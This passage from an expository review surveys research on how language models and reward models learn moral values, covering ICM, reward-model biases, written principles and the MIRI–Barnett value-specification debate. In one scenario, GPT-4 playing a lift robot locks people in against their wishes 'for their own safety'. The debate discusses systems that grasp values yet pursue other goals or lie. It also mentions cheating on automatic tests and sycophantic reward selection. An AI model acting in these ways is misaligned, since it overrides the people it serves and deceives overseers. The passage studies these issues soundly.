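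In the first experiment, BERT was trained on 7,500 examples. On sentiment, it did about as well on new sentences as on its training sentences. On moral foundations, it did much worse on new cases than on its training cases, even in versions of the task where it had learned the training labels almost perfectly. The researchers then reduced the foundations to two categories, to make the tasks more comparable, and increased the training set in steps from 1,000 to 210,000 examples. Accuracy on sentiment rose towards 100%. Accuracy on moral foundations did not improve on one collection of cases and improved only slightly on the other.

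Liu and colleagues infer that the moral task was not simply too difficult, since the model could fit the training labels. But a network can memorise labels even when they are partly arbitrary. If labellers often disagree about whether a birthday party involves authority or fairness, no amount of data will bring accuracy on new cases near 100%. The flat curve could therefore be due to unreliable labels, a poor match between morality and wording, or both, and the comparison with sentiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

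The researchers also studied two larger models, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, after training them to produce moral verdicts and short rules of thumb. For each new situation, they ranked a sample of training cases by how similar the model's internal representations were, giving more weight to cases the model had learned well. In at least 91% of tests, the model was more likely to give the new situation the answers from the more similar cases. This confirms that the models generalise by similarity, but a model that had fully learned the concept of fairness would do the same if it represented all unfair acts as alike. The kind of similarity therefore matters, and the researchers found that the models still relied largely on similarities of meaning and wording, even after training methods that improved performance.

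Delphi's 92.8% seems at odds with these results, but one difference is that Delphi gave verdicts, while BERT had to name the value behind them. Good and bad acts often differ in vocabulary, as "helping" and "stealing" do, so a model can get many verdicts right from the same clues that reveal sentiment. Those clues help less when the model has to group acts by the value they violate. Connecting the party case to the hidden cannabis case is closer to what Margaret Little had in mind when she asked what all cruel acts have in common.

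### Where the prior knowledge went

If a network predicts the verdicts on held-out cases, those verdicts can be learned from cases described in a certain way. This is informative, because the choices of millions of Moral Machine players might not have followed a pattern that a small network could find. But part of the network's success comes from how the cases are described, and a high score doesn't measure how much, because the test cases are described in the same way as the training cases. Guarini's network had a ready-made symbol for self-defence and Agrawal's had a fixed set of characters, so neither had to pick out the relevant facts of a situation from all the others.

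Delphi had no such list, but it started from far more knowledge than either of them. Jiang's team built it on Google's T5, a pretrained language model with 11 billion parameters, which other researchers had trained further to answer common-sense questions. The team deliberately chose a base with this knowledge. A system has to know what electricity does to people to judge whether someone may ask a child to touch an electric socket with a coin, and the verdict "it's wrong" does not contain that information.

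Delphi's results with less training data show how much this starting point contributed. When trained on 0.1% of the examples, at most about 1,700 judgements, it agreed with the labels 86.9% of the time. The remaining 99.9% added about six percentage points. A network starting from random weights would have had to learn English from the same judgements before it could learn anything about right and wrong.

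## Experiments that separate the labels from pretraining

Delphi's success with few labels suggests that its base model supplied much of what it needed. Researchers can measure the contributions of labels and pretraining more directly by changing one at a time. Some have tested what a pretrained model can do without human labels, and others have kept the labels fixed and swapped the base model.

### How a model can label its own training data

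*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) describes Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), a method in which a pretrained model labels a set of examples and then trains on its own labels instead of supplied ones. This is called unsupervised elicitation because it is meant to draw on a concept the model already has, without teaching it a new one.

ICM starts from a list of claims with no verdicts. For a reward model, each claim says that one response is more helpful and harmless than another, and the label is "True" or "False". ICM looks for the set of labels that maximises

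$$U = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other claims and their labels}) - I$$

where $x_i$ is a claim and $y_i$ is its label. The sum is called mutual predictability. To calculate one term, ICM hides a claim's label, puts all the other labelled claims in the model's prompt, and reads off the probability that the model gives to the hidden label. The sum is high when the labels follow a single idea that the model can pick up. $I$ counts contradictions, such as calling A better than B and also B better than A. The constant $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two parts and starts at 50.

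Wen and colleagues give an example with four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that cheating on a program's automatic tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of each. Suppose that with sensible labels, the model can predict each label from the others with probability 0.9. Then U is 50 × 4 × log 0.9, or −21. If the labels instead mark honesty as more harmless in one pair and cheating as more harmless in the other, the model might do no better than 0.5 on each, and U would be −139.

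Labels that favour both lying and cheating would also follow a single rule without contradiction. However, the word "harmless" appeared many times in the model's pretraining data, so the model assigns these labels a lower probability. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone cannot distinguish a reward from its opposite, but here the model can distinguish them using what it learned about the word "harmless" in pretraining.

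Contradictions need separate treatment. If every claim is labelled "True", the model might predict each label with probability 0.95, which contributes −10 to U. The two contradictions subtract only 4 more points, 2 for each pair because the formula counts it in both directions. U is then −14, so these absurd labels score higher than the sensible ones. Wen and colleagues found that maximising U alone left many contradictions, so ICM also repairs them as it runs.

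With 2,048 claims there are 2^2048 possible sets of labels, far too many to try. ICM searches among them step by step:

1. It gives random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
2. It picks another claim, favouring those logically connected to claims that already have labels, and gives it the label that the model finds most likely given the others.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, it tries the consistent combinations for the two claims and keeps the one with the highest U.
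4. It accepts the result if U has risen. If U has fallen by an amount d, it accepts the result with probability e^(−d/T), where T is a "temperature" that falls as the search goes on.
5. It repeats these steps, sometimes returning to claims it has already labelled.

The search has a 61% chance of accepting a fall of 5 points when T is 10, but only a 0.7% chance when T is 1. It can therefore move away from a bad start early on, but rarely accepts such a fall later. Even when all the starting labels were wrong, accuracy on one task fell only moderately.

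### Results against human labels

Wen and colleagues trained or prompted Llama models with ICM's labels and compared the results with those from an answer key or from people's labels:

| Task | Accuracy with other labels | Accuracy with ICM labels |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting correct solutions to school maths problems | 78.1% (answer key) | 77.0% |
| Spotting true answers to questions that invite misconceptions | 92.0% (answer key) | 90.9% |
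| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 65.5% (human labels) | 68.0% |
| Guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5% (answer key) | 79.7% |

Of these tasks, only choosing between replies directly involves value concepts. Each human training label for that task came from one person, while the test used the majority vote of four people, so some of ICM's 2.5-point advantage may come from avoiding individual labellers' mistakes. On the blog posts, people were right only 60% of the time, so training on their labels would have limited the model's accuracy.

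The team also trained a reward model for an assistant based on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. The pretrained model labelled 5,000 pairs of outputs according to which was "more helpful, harmless, and honest", and the team trained it further on those labels. They trained a second reward model on high-quality human labels, then used each reward model to train an assistant for 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning. Another reward model gave the two assistants' answers about the same score on average. The assistant trained without human labels did better on chat and safety but worse on maths and coding.

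ICM does less well when the reward models themselves are compared. The Sonnet-based model trained on 5,000 unlabelled pairs beat one trained on 512 human labels by 6% on average, but did worse on average than one trained on 5,000 human labels. The human labels helped most on two difficult sets of test questions, where most of the reward models scored close to chance and the model trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%.

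The reward model did receive some human guidance. Somebody chose the words "helpful, harmless, and honest", which served as a very short written principle. Together with pretraining, those words replaced thousands of labels.

In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) investigated which parts of ICM account for its performance. Showing models a few randomly labelled examples was enough to close 53–93% of the performance gap between no examples and many correctly labelled ones. When models chose between replies, one randomly labelled example came within a percentage point of the performance with correct labels. A random label contains no information about helpfulness, so the example must have helped by showing the model what sort of question it was answering.

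A simple method that fed the model's predictions back as new examples and removed contradictions closed 83–100% of the gap. These results used about 2,000 training examples. With about 30,000 examples, correct labels raised accuracy by roughly another 10 points, while the simple methods mostly failed to improve or fell to near-chance accuracy. The researchers did not test ICM at this size. They suggest that large amounts of labelled data teach a model something new as well as drawing on abilities it already had.

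They also found reasons for caution about ICM. In the task about misconceptions, the consistency rule used the answer key to decide which answers had to share a label, which leaked some information from the key to ICM. When they ran ICM on the choice between replies, accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before ICM had labelled 256 examples. Wen's team confirmed that the settings were the same. The simpler methods' results still support the broader finding that a pretrained model needs very little help to make these judgements.

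### A preference for the sun

Wen and colleagues designed one task that ICM should fail. They imagined someone who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and generated pairs of poems in which exactly one mentioned it. They told the model only to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than guessing.

The preferred poem always contains the word "sun". This rule is far simpler than helpfulness, and a few dozen labels would make it obvious. The model had certainly learned the word, but nothing led it to connect the word with the quality of a poem. Wen and colleagues say that the concept was not salient. Salience is how readily a pretrained model uses a concept to sort a set of examples, and it depends on the question as well as the examples. If the question had mentioned the sun, the model would probably have found the rule easily.

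Ordinary labels can convey a preference that nobody has put into words. A family may use "kind" in a slightly unusual way, or a company may want its assistant to decline requests that most people find harmless. Without labels or an explanation, a model can only use the usual meaning.

### Moral judgements without moral labels

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) tested whether moral concepts are salient enough for ICM to elicit. They used ICM with four pretrained models to label 2,024 judgements from the Norm Bank, Delphi's training data. ICM's labels matched the crowdworkers' at least 81% of the time for every model, more often than labels from the chat versions of the same models did. Training on ICM's labels worked about as well as training on human labels.

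The team also used 1,024 items from each of four parts of the ETHICS dataset. Results varied widely between them:

| ETHICS items | Model | Accuracy without examples | Accuracy with ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense morality | Llama 3.1, 8B | 65% | 86% |
| Commonsense morality | Mistral, 7B | 67% | 96% |
| Utilitarian | Llama 3.1, 8B | 52% | 60% |
| Utilitarian | Llama 3.1, 70B | 76% | 82% |
| Utilitarian | Mistral, 7B | 49% | 60% |

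Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the low utilitarian scores to the difficulty of weighing consequences for different people. But the items ask which of two events is more pleasant. In their example, both events are an afternoon of hide-and-seek with a younger brother, who giggles in one version and gets tired enough to nap without whining in the other. Choosing between them requires little weighing of consequences for different people. The scores may instead be low because the differences are too small, or too much a matter of taste, for the meaning of "pleasant" to determine the answer.

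In another test, the models judged statements that members of various groups have particular human rights, and a denial counted as social bias. The error rate was 12% for pretrained models and 4% with ICM. But a model that denies that people from North Korea have the right to leave their country may be describing the law there. The models erred much less often when the statements said people "should have" a right, which makes the question clearly moral.

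The team then trained a reward model without human labels. ICM labelled 4,000 Norm Bank examples, and the team used these to train a first reward model, which labelled the rest of the set of about 199,000. A final reward model trained on the full set agreed with the human verdicts in 71–75% of new cases, close to the rate for a reward model trained on human labels.

The models may have seen the benchmarks during pretraining. ETHICS had been public for years, and some of its longer cases come from a Reddit forum where readers vote on whether the person telling the story was in the wrong. Their training data could also have included the original posts and the readers' verdicts. The weak results without examples suggest that the models could not simply recite the answers, but a few examples in the right format might have helped them recall some. The models did not do well on the utilitarian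 items, which is some evidence that they had not memorised the whole dataset.

Wen and colleagues guarded better against recall in the Claude experiment, because the pairs of outputs were not in the model's pretraining data. But that experiment tested general helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, so it doesn't show how much of the 96% on commonsense morality was recall. Moral cases written after a model's pretraining would be a better test.

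Contamination is also hard to distinguish from ordinary moral knowledge. If a model has already seen the verdict on a test case, its success on that case is not evidence that it can judge new ones. But reading thousands of similar discussions is how pretrained models are supposed to come to understand values.

### When another concept is more salient

Many standard test sets have no feature more salient than the one researchers want. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built harder ones in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. In place of ICM, they tested a method that needs less compute and repeatedly uses a model's predictions as examples for its next predictions. They also tested probes, which look for a direction in a model's internal activity that separates true claims from false ones.

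One dataset contained political statements, each labelled for truth and for political leaning, and the two labels were uncorrelated. When the prompt was about political leaning, every method's answers matched the political labels better than the truth labels. When the prompt was about truth, nearly all the methods still sorted the statements by politics, except for methods that combined many probes.

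The same thing happened with comments from a news site. When the prompt asked about sexual explicitness, most methods' answers matched the toxicity labels at least as well as the explicitness labels. The stand-in for ICM avoided this mistake here, but made it with the political statements.

The team also added distractions to maths problems. When the prompt included a character agreeing with one of the solutions, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Agreement is a particularly worrying distraction for a reward model because people often like to hear that they are right, so a model meant to pick the more helpful reply could pick the more agreeable one instead.

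The team also tested the unsupervised methods on a mix of maths solutions and political claims about what ought to happen, which have no agreed answer. All the methods were about as confident about the political claims as about the maths, whereas a good method would have been confident only about the maths. A reward model with the same fault would give firm scores on questions where its labellers were evenly split.

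Rare concepts also caused problems. Canavan and colleagues trained methods to detect malicious computer commands from sets in which at least 99% of the commands were safe. No method that learned from these sets scored above 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Cruelty is also rare in a chatbot's ordinary replies, so it might be hard for a model to detect without labels, even if the model has already learned the concept well.

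### Ten reward models and their base models

Experiments that change the base model can show how much of its influence remains after training on human labels. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) developed a way to detect this influence in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They asked ten reward models what the greatest thing ever was, in one word, and had each model score every token in its vocabulary (the words and pieces of text it handles as units) as an answer. The vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens in models based on Google's Gemma and about 128,000 in those based on Meta's Llama 3.

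This exhaustive search finds answers that researchers might not think to test. The Gemma-based model that favoured "Love" also gave high scores to "felicity", "wonder" and the rare word "sonder", the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. The Llama-based model gave "freedom" a score of 3.36 and "LOVE" 3.25. The two models therefore differed more in how they ranked good things than in what they scored as good.

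The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores to words for violence, while the Llama-based model gave its lowest scores mostly to fragments of code. Both also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups. The researchers suspect that these words often appear in the rejected replies in the training data. If so, the models learned a spurious feature from the labels. Labellers who reject hateful replies can unintentionally teach a reward model to penalise any mention of the people those replies attack.

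In 2026, Christian and colleagues studied the difference between Gemma and Llama more systematically. They used 54 versions of the question, half of which asked for the worst thing, and psychologists' word lists for two kinds of value. "Agency" covers individual goals such as freedom and success, and "communion" covers relationships such as love and friendship. Across ten reward models, the Llama-based ones ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. The differences were medium-sized.

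The same pattern appeared in the probabilities that Gemma and Llama themselves gave to these words, both in their chat versions and straight after pretraining. To find the largest differences between two language models, the team used a score for each word:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)(\log q - \log p)$$

Here p and q are the probabilities that Gemma and Llama give to the word. If Gemma gives "Freedom" a probability of 0.1 and Llama gives it 0.5, the score is 0.3 × log 5, or 0.48. Multiplying by the average probability stops very rare words from dominating the list. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Gemma model with a Llama model, and the gap generally grew with model size.

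The team then trained its own reward models to see whether labels could remove the difference. Each pair of models had the same preference data and settings, but one started from Gemma and the other from Llama. The training sets ranged from about 13,000 to 106,000 preference pairs. In a run with 77,000 pairs, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed during roughly the first third of training, and then persisted. The Gemma-based model's scores rose for words like "choice", while the Llama-based model's rose for words like "families", so the labels were bringing the two models' scores closer together.

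Narrowing the gap substantially took about 100,000 pairs. Even then, reward models based on a third language model, Qwen, still favoured communion words more than Llama-based ones did. A gap also remained between two reward models that other developers had trained on more than 630,000 pairs. However, those developers deliberately preserved some of the base model's abilities during training, which may also have preserved its values.

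People could reasonably answer either "love" or "freedom", and few preference pairs are likely to compare the two. The lasting gap therefore shows that two reward models can train on the same labels and still differ on matters those labels barely address. It does not show that a reward model would keep a preference that its labels clearly contradicted.

### Labels as a way of selecting a concept

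Labels may mainly select among concepts the model already has. This would explain why labels seem hardly to matter in Wen's results, and why Christian's seem to show that even 100,000 labels can fail to correct a base model. When the task description clearly identifies one concept, as "helpful" usually does, the model needs few labels or none. When two concepts compete, as truth and political leaning did, labels can show which one people want only if the labelled cases separate them. Otherwise, the base model's preference remains.

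This would also explain why small amounts of data can be enough. Suppose pretraining gave a model 1,000 concepts that might fit a task. Specifying one of them takes about 10 bits, since 2^10 is 1,024. Under the bound that Goldblum and colleagues discuss, 1,000 labels would guarantee with 95% confidence that the error rate on similar new cases was at most 7 percentage points above the training error. If the learner instead had to build a 1,000-bit rule for itself, the guaranteed margin would be 19 points even with 10,000 labels. The calculation assumes that the model formed its 1,000 concepts without seeing the test labels, which is another reason contamination matters.

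Labels must do more than select concepts the model learned in pretraining. The Sonnet-based reward model learned to judge some difficult cases from 5,000 human labels but not from ICM, and 30,000 correct labels continued to improve the models in Shrivastava's experiments. Labels can also refine a concept or combine several into a new one, and the experiments don't show how much of the effect is selection and how much is new learning.

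The explanation also risks being circular. Canavan and colleagues inferred that political leaning was more salient than truth partly because the methods detected it. If salience just means whatever a method detects, it cannot explain why the method detected it. Researchers would need to measure salience independently and use it to predict the outcome of a new experiment. The sun-poem test comes closer to this, since Wen's team expected the failure in advance.

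A larger pretrained model probably makes it easier for labels to select a concept like kindness, but it also has better representations of similar concepts, such as "what this labeller would approve of" or "what sounds kind". The right concept has to be easier to pick out than the others that fit the same labels, and representing values better does not guarantee that.

### Knowing values and being directed at them

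These findings bear on an older argument about AI safety. Nate Soares, whose example of mechanical dolls illustrated how labels can miss what matters, and his colleagues Eliezer Yudkowsky and Rob Bensinger at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have argued that it would be very hard to make a powerful AI system pursue what people value. After the release of GPT-4, some people asked whether its good grasp of common sense should make them less worried.

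*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) makes a careful case that it should. The argument is about specifying values, which means obtaining a function that people can actually use to tell good outcomes from bad ones. A system might understand values without solving this problem, because it could lie or stay silent when asked. Barnett does not claim that MIRI thought AI would fail to understand human values, or that GPT-4 cares about them.

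Barnett quotes several passages in which MIRI's writers treated specification as difficult. Soares had written that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". Yet people can ask GPT-4 whether an outcome is good and usually get a reasonable answer. Barnett thought GPT-4 was approaching the reliability of an ordinary person and that later models would improve on it. If one of two difficult problems is easier than expected, people should become somewhat more optimistic about the overall problem, even if the other remains unsolved.

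Barnett anticipated the possible objection that a powerful system needs a much better guide than ordinary human judgement. In an essay by Yudkowsky, someone wishes for his mother to be far from a burning building, and the wish is granted in a way that harms her. Ordinary human judgement would have been enough to avoid this, because the wish left out things that any ordinary person would have wanted. Looking back a year later, Barnett wrote that many people around 2015 had imagined AI systems following flawed instructions too literally, whereas language models usually do what their users mean.

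Yudkowsky replied that this confuses what an AI system can predict with what it prefers. He had always expected a superintelligent system to predict people's approval easily. He argued that the complexity of values matters because all of it has to get into the system's preferences, and any missing part could be disastrous. He thinks accurate prediction is necessary for this but does little to bring it about.

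There is a good argument for treating a system's beliefs and its goals differently. Training tends to correct false beliefs about people because they lead to bad predictions. But a system with the wrong goals may predict just as well as one with the right goals, so its predictions could improve for years without its goals getting any better.

In the discussion with Barnett, Soares pointed out that the abstract of his value learning paper had already said a machine could understand its designers' intentions and still not act on them. He also denied that GPT-4 had solved the part of the problem he cared about, saying its moral judgement was "not in the right format for hooking up to a superintelligent optimization process". Naming a goal that would stay good however hard a system pursued it is a different task from answering everyday moral questions. As a partial test, he suggested training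 a model only on text from before 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He did not expect the models of the next few years to work out independently how hard it is to name such a goal directly.

Bensinger accepted that Barnett had described something more specific than understanding language. But he did not think MIRI had ever considered a function matching ordinary human judgement an important part of the problem, and he did not expect such a function to solve much. Barnett answered with a passage, presumably by Yudkowsky, about a function that takes a physical description of the universe and returns what people truly value. According to the passage, having such a function "probably solves the whole problem". That function would have to be far better than GPT-4, though, so the passage supports Barnett only if human-level judgement is good enough.

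Barnett has the stronger case that people can now easily get a usable description of human values. GPT-4 could have explained why Soares's dolls are no substitute for happy people, without any programmer labelling dolls to teach it. But MIRI's writers are more convincing when they argue that this knowledge may not control what a system does. The experiments on political statements are a small example. A pretrained model can contain a good deal of information about which claims are true, but most of the methods Canavan's team used to pick out the true claims sorted them by politics instead.

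## Experiments that add written principles or named features

Developers can help a model identify which concept its labels are about by stating the concept in words, splitting the judgement into named qualities, or giving the model people's judgements of which cases are alike. Researchers have tried all three, but they haven't always compared the results with those of a model trained only on the labels.

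### One pair of replies, two rankings

Suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt. Reply A tells them to blot the stain and soak the shirt in cold water. Reply B also explains what to do if the stain has dried, which products damage cotton, and why the shirt should stay out of the dryer until the stain is gone. A labeller following the principle "prefer brevity" picks A, and one following "prefer completeness" picks B.

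The label records only the choice, so if half the labels come from each kind of labeller, a Bradley-Terry model will give the two replies equal scores. A model that also reads the principle can learn a different ranking for each:

| What the model reads | Labels it has to fit | Best-fitting chance that A wins |
|---|---|---|
| Both replies | Half A, half B | 50% |
| Both replies and "prefer brevity" | All A | Close to 100% |
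| Both replies and "prefer completeness" | All B | Close to 0% |

*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) introduced a dataset, written by GPT-4 Turbo, in which each pair of replies comes with two criteria that rank them in opposite orders. Without a criterion, each of the nine models tested chose the correct reply 49–52% of the time. With one, a reward model with 7 billion parameters was right 86.7% of the time, and further training on about 34,000 examples raised this to 98.5% on new prompts.

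A criterion adds less in ordinary use than that jump suggests, because nobody could guess the right answers in this dataset without one. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, adding a criterion for each category of question raised the trained model's accuracy from 83.8% to 87.1%. On votes from Chatbot Arena, where GPT-4 had to guess what each user wanted, accuracy rose only from 77.2% to 78.1%.

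A few labels can be enough to find a suitable description. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo label pairs of responses as five imaginary users would, then write a profile of each user from a sample of these choices. The trained model agreed with the users 52.8% of the time without a profile, 63.7% with a profile written from two choices, 76.2% with one written from 32, and 80.3% with the true profile. Here too, the labels probably selected a standard that the model had already learned.

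### Reading a principle before judging

Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RewardAnything*, trained a reward model to apply whatever principle a user writes. The model takes the principle, a prompt and several answers as input, writes out its reasoning, then scores and ranks the answers. The team trained it by reinforcement learning, with a larger penalty for ranking two answers in the wrong order when they differed greatly in quality than when they were close in quality.

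The team wrote 200 principles about the content, structure, tone, logic and style of answers, and kept 50 of them for testing. Four large language models ranked answers by how well they followed each principle, and an algorithm extracted an order on which most of the four agreed. This produced about 4,000 ranked lists for training, equivalent to 173,000 preference pairs. Two people checked every ranking in the test set. Yu and colleagues report these results on the 50 new principles:

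| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, the base model, reading the principle | 71.3% |
| RewardAnything, trained and tested without principles | 67.4% |
| RewardAnything, trained and tested with principles | 81.9% |
| GPT-4.1, reading the principle | 82.5% |

Like a model given only the two replies about the wine stain, the model without principles had no information about which standard each label followed, and there were 150 of them. It still did better than chance, presumably because some answers were better by most standards. The comparison between the model trained with principles and the base model is more informative. Both read the principle, so the gain of about 11 points came from training on other principles. GPT-4.1 had an advantage because it was one of the four models that supplied the rankings.

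A principle can also rule out a spurious feature. The hard part of a test called RM-Bench pairs short correct answers with wrong ones that are longer and better formatted. Conventional reward models scored between 35% and 56% on it, even though Yu's team put a principle about accuracy in the models' prompts. RewardAnything scored 84.4% with that principle. Its base model scored 74.4%, so it had much of its advantage over the conventional models before the special training.

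Telling the model that good answers are "accurate and detailed" sometimes worked less well than telling it only that good answers are preferable, apparently because accuracy and detail conflict and the principle didn't rank them. Adding that a correct short answer always beats a wrong long one worked much better. Writing such a sentence takes very little work compared with collecting a new set of labels, but the writer has to know that length is the problem.

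### Where the principles come from

The best-known use of written principles is Anthropic's Constitutional AI. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) describe how it works in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*. People write a list of principles, and a language model criticises and revises its own answers using principles drawn at random from the list. The developers train a new model on the revisions. A model then compares pairs of the new model's answers, again using a random principle, and these comparisons guide reinforcement learning. The principles replace human labels about harm. In a later project, about 1,000 American adults helped write the list, submitting more than 1,100 statements and casting over 38,000 votes.

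Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, extracted principles from existing human comments on pairs of answers to some 40,000 prompts. A language model turned each comment into yes-or-no judgements, such as "code readability: no", and had to quote the words that supported each one. The team kept only principles that matched something in every other annotator's comments, which cut 1.2 million judgements to about 100,000, covering 1,414 principles. They removed "helpfulness" because it was an overall verdict, not a particular reason. Reward models trained to predict these judgements could outperform Bradley-Terry models trained on the same prompts and answers. However, more than 7,000 people wrote the comments, and writing two to ten sentences is far more work than clicking on the better answer.

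Many of the newest methods use a language model to write rubrics, which are lists of criteria for marking an answer. *CDRRM* (2026) and *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) start from labelled pairs. A language model proposes criteria that would explain each label, and the method keeps those that lead a judge to the same choice as the label. *RightDiff* (2026) has the model list the differences between two answers before it writes criteria, and reports the best accuracy so far on RewardBench and RM-Bench.

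Checking that criteria agree with a label can't show that they were the labeller's reasons. If a labeller chose the short reply about the wine stain, "is brief" and "avoids alarming warnings" would both agree with the label. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) reports a related problem, in which reinforcement learning made a rubric-writing model better at predicting preferences but reduced the fidelity of its rubrics.

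In *C2* (2026), a reward model trained on preference labels became less accurate when it wrote its own rubrics. *C2* addressed this by training on just under 5,000 labelled pairs, each with at least one helpful and one misleading rubric. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 78.5%, matching a conventional counterpart that used rubrics from a model four times as large.

### Scores for named qualities

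A concept-bottleneck reward model scores an answer on a list of named qualities and calculates the reward from those scores alone. Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, used ten qualities, including helpfulness, correctness, honesty, safety and verbosity. The reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{10} w_k(x)\, c_k(x,y)$$

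where $c_k$ is the answer's score on quality $k$ and $w_k$ is the weight of that quality for this prompt. One part of the network learns the scores and another learns the weights.

Suppose such a model scored only brevity and completeness, and gave reply A 0.9 for brevity and 0.3 for completeness, and reply B 0.2 and 0.9. With weights of 3 for brevity and 1 for completeness, A's reward is 3.0 and B's is 1.5, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives A an 82% chance of being preferred. With the weights swapped, the rewards are 1.8 and 2.9, and A's chance falls to 25%. But the weights depend only on the prompt, so unless the person asking about the stain hints at what they want, somebody has to change them by hand.

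This design needs a label for each quality as well as for the overall preference. Laguna's team therefore selected the labels predicted to reduce the model's uncertainty most, from a dataset of about 64,000 prompts with four answers each. The baseline used randomly selected labels. Targeted selection made the model's judgements of the ten qualities improve faster, but its accuracy on overall preferences stayed about the same.

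The experiment doesn't show whether named qualities help a reward model predict what people prefer. It didn't include an ordinary reward model for comparison, and GPT-4o supplied the labels for the qualities. The team calculated the overall preferences as a weighted sum of those labels, so the ten qualities were guaranteed to be enough to predict them. Real labellers may care about something that isn't on the list, such as kindness, and the model couldn't learn it, just as Basu's simulated car couldn't learn to avoid hard braking.

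Pretraining may already provide much of the information in the extra labels. Laguna and colleagues mainly used a base model that was older than their dataset. When they used one whose pretraining data probably included the dataset, extra labels for the qualities helped little or not at all.

Researchers can also supply the names of values and let a model learn what they mean. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do this in simulations of firefighting and of choosing a road route. Their method learns a separate reward for each named value, and then the weight that each simulated person gives to it. In the route simulations, the values tended to be correlated, which made the weights harder to identify.

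### Whether a principle only moves the problem

Telling a model to choose the less cruel reply doesn't teach it what cruelty is. A critic can therefore argue that written principles don't explain how a model learns value concepts, because it must already understand the words to apply them. The same objection applies to a list of named qualities.

He and colleagues give an example of how a rule can go wrong. They had GPT-4 play a robot operating a lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to harm people or to let them come to harm through inaction. In the scenario, a couple asked to go to the lobby during a lockdown for a deadly virus, and GPT-4 locked them in the lift for their own safety. Asimov's wording permits this response, though few people would want it.

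Defenders of written principles can answer that researchers can separately test whether a model understands a criterion. Pitis and colleagues did this by telling models to rate poor answers higher. A model that followed the instruction would almost always reverse its usual choices, but a small version of Llama 3 still chose the normally better answer 86.5% of the time on one dataset. The reward model they had trained on reversals chose it 29.3% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 30.9%, so even these models did not always follow the instruction. Ordinary accuracy would not have revealed this, because a model that doesn't follow the instruction "prefer accurate answers" may choose accurate answers anyway.

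In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge considers one answer and one criterion at a time, so researchers can see which criteria it gets wrong, whereas a single preference label combines all the criteria. Wang's team made a test of 487 cases in which three people all agreed that one answer met a criterion, such as containing no repetition, and the other did not.

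A model may understand every word of an ambiguous rule and still choose an unexpected reading, so ambiguous rules need a different kind of test. A study by He and colleagues measured how often a panel of models disagreed about whether behaviour in 5,000 real scenarios complied with a rule. Rewriting the rules reduced disagreement, as did telling the models how to interpret them. But models that learned from similar text could agree on a reading that the rule's author would reject.

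The critic is right that a written principle doesn't itself teach the model a concept. The model learns the concept mostly in pretraining. Relying on pretraining is still useful, because a model that understands a few thousand ordinary words can apply many combinations of them without new labels for each. The evidence is strongest for qualities that are easy to check, such as brevity and repetition. To test whether a model understands "cruel", researchers would again need people to label cases, and the test would cover only the kinds of cruelty someone thought to include.

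### Borrowing people's sense of similarity

People can also supply knowledge by saying which cases are alike, without naming any value. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) tested this in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, using 50 short descriptions of actions adapted from the ETHICS dataset, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper and refusing to pay a taxi driver after a ride.

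The learner faced a bandit problem, in which it chose one of ten actions each round and saw only that action's reward. The reward was close to the average score, from 0 to 100, that 20 people had given the action for a value such as honesty. The learner trained for 1,000 rounds on 25 of the actions, then faced the other 25 without further feedback.

The learner also had a fixed table showing how similar each action was to every other. It predicted an action's score from the scores of actions it had tried, giving more weight to similar ones. If the table rates theft as similar to refusing to pay, one bad score for stealing the quarter lowers the predicted score for refusing to pay for the taxi. The table supplies the measure of similarity that labels alone do not determine, as Tsu's discussion of jade showed.

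Wynn and colleagues compared a table based on people's judgements with one based on the lengths of the descriptions, by which stealing the quarter is much like wearing a scary costume to a party. On the 25 new actions, the results for four of the values were:

| Value | Mean score, human similarities | Mean score, length similarities | Bad choices in 1,000, human | Bad choices in 1,000, length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
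| Fairness | 85.4 | 51.1 | 3 | 430 |
| Morality | 71.3 | 51.6 | 18 | 438 |
| Honesty | 71.9 | 47.9 | 75 | 547 |
| Compassion | 57.5 | 39.6 | 410 | 562 |

The human table also made learning safer. For morality, the learner made about 38 bad choices (actions that people scored below 50) while learning, compared with 594 with the length table.

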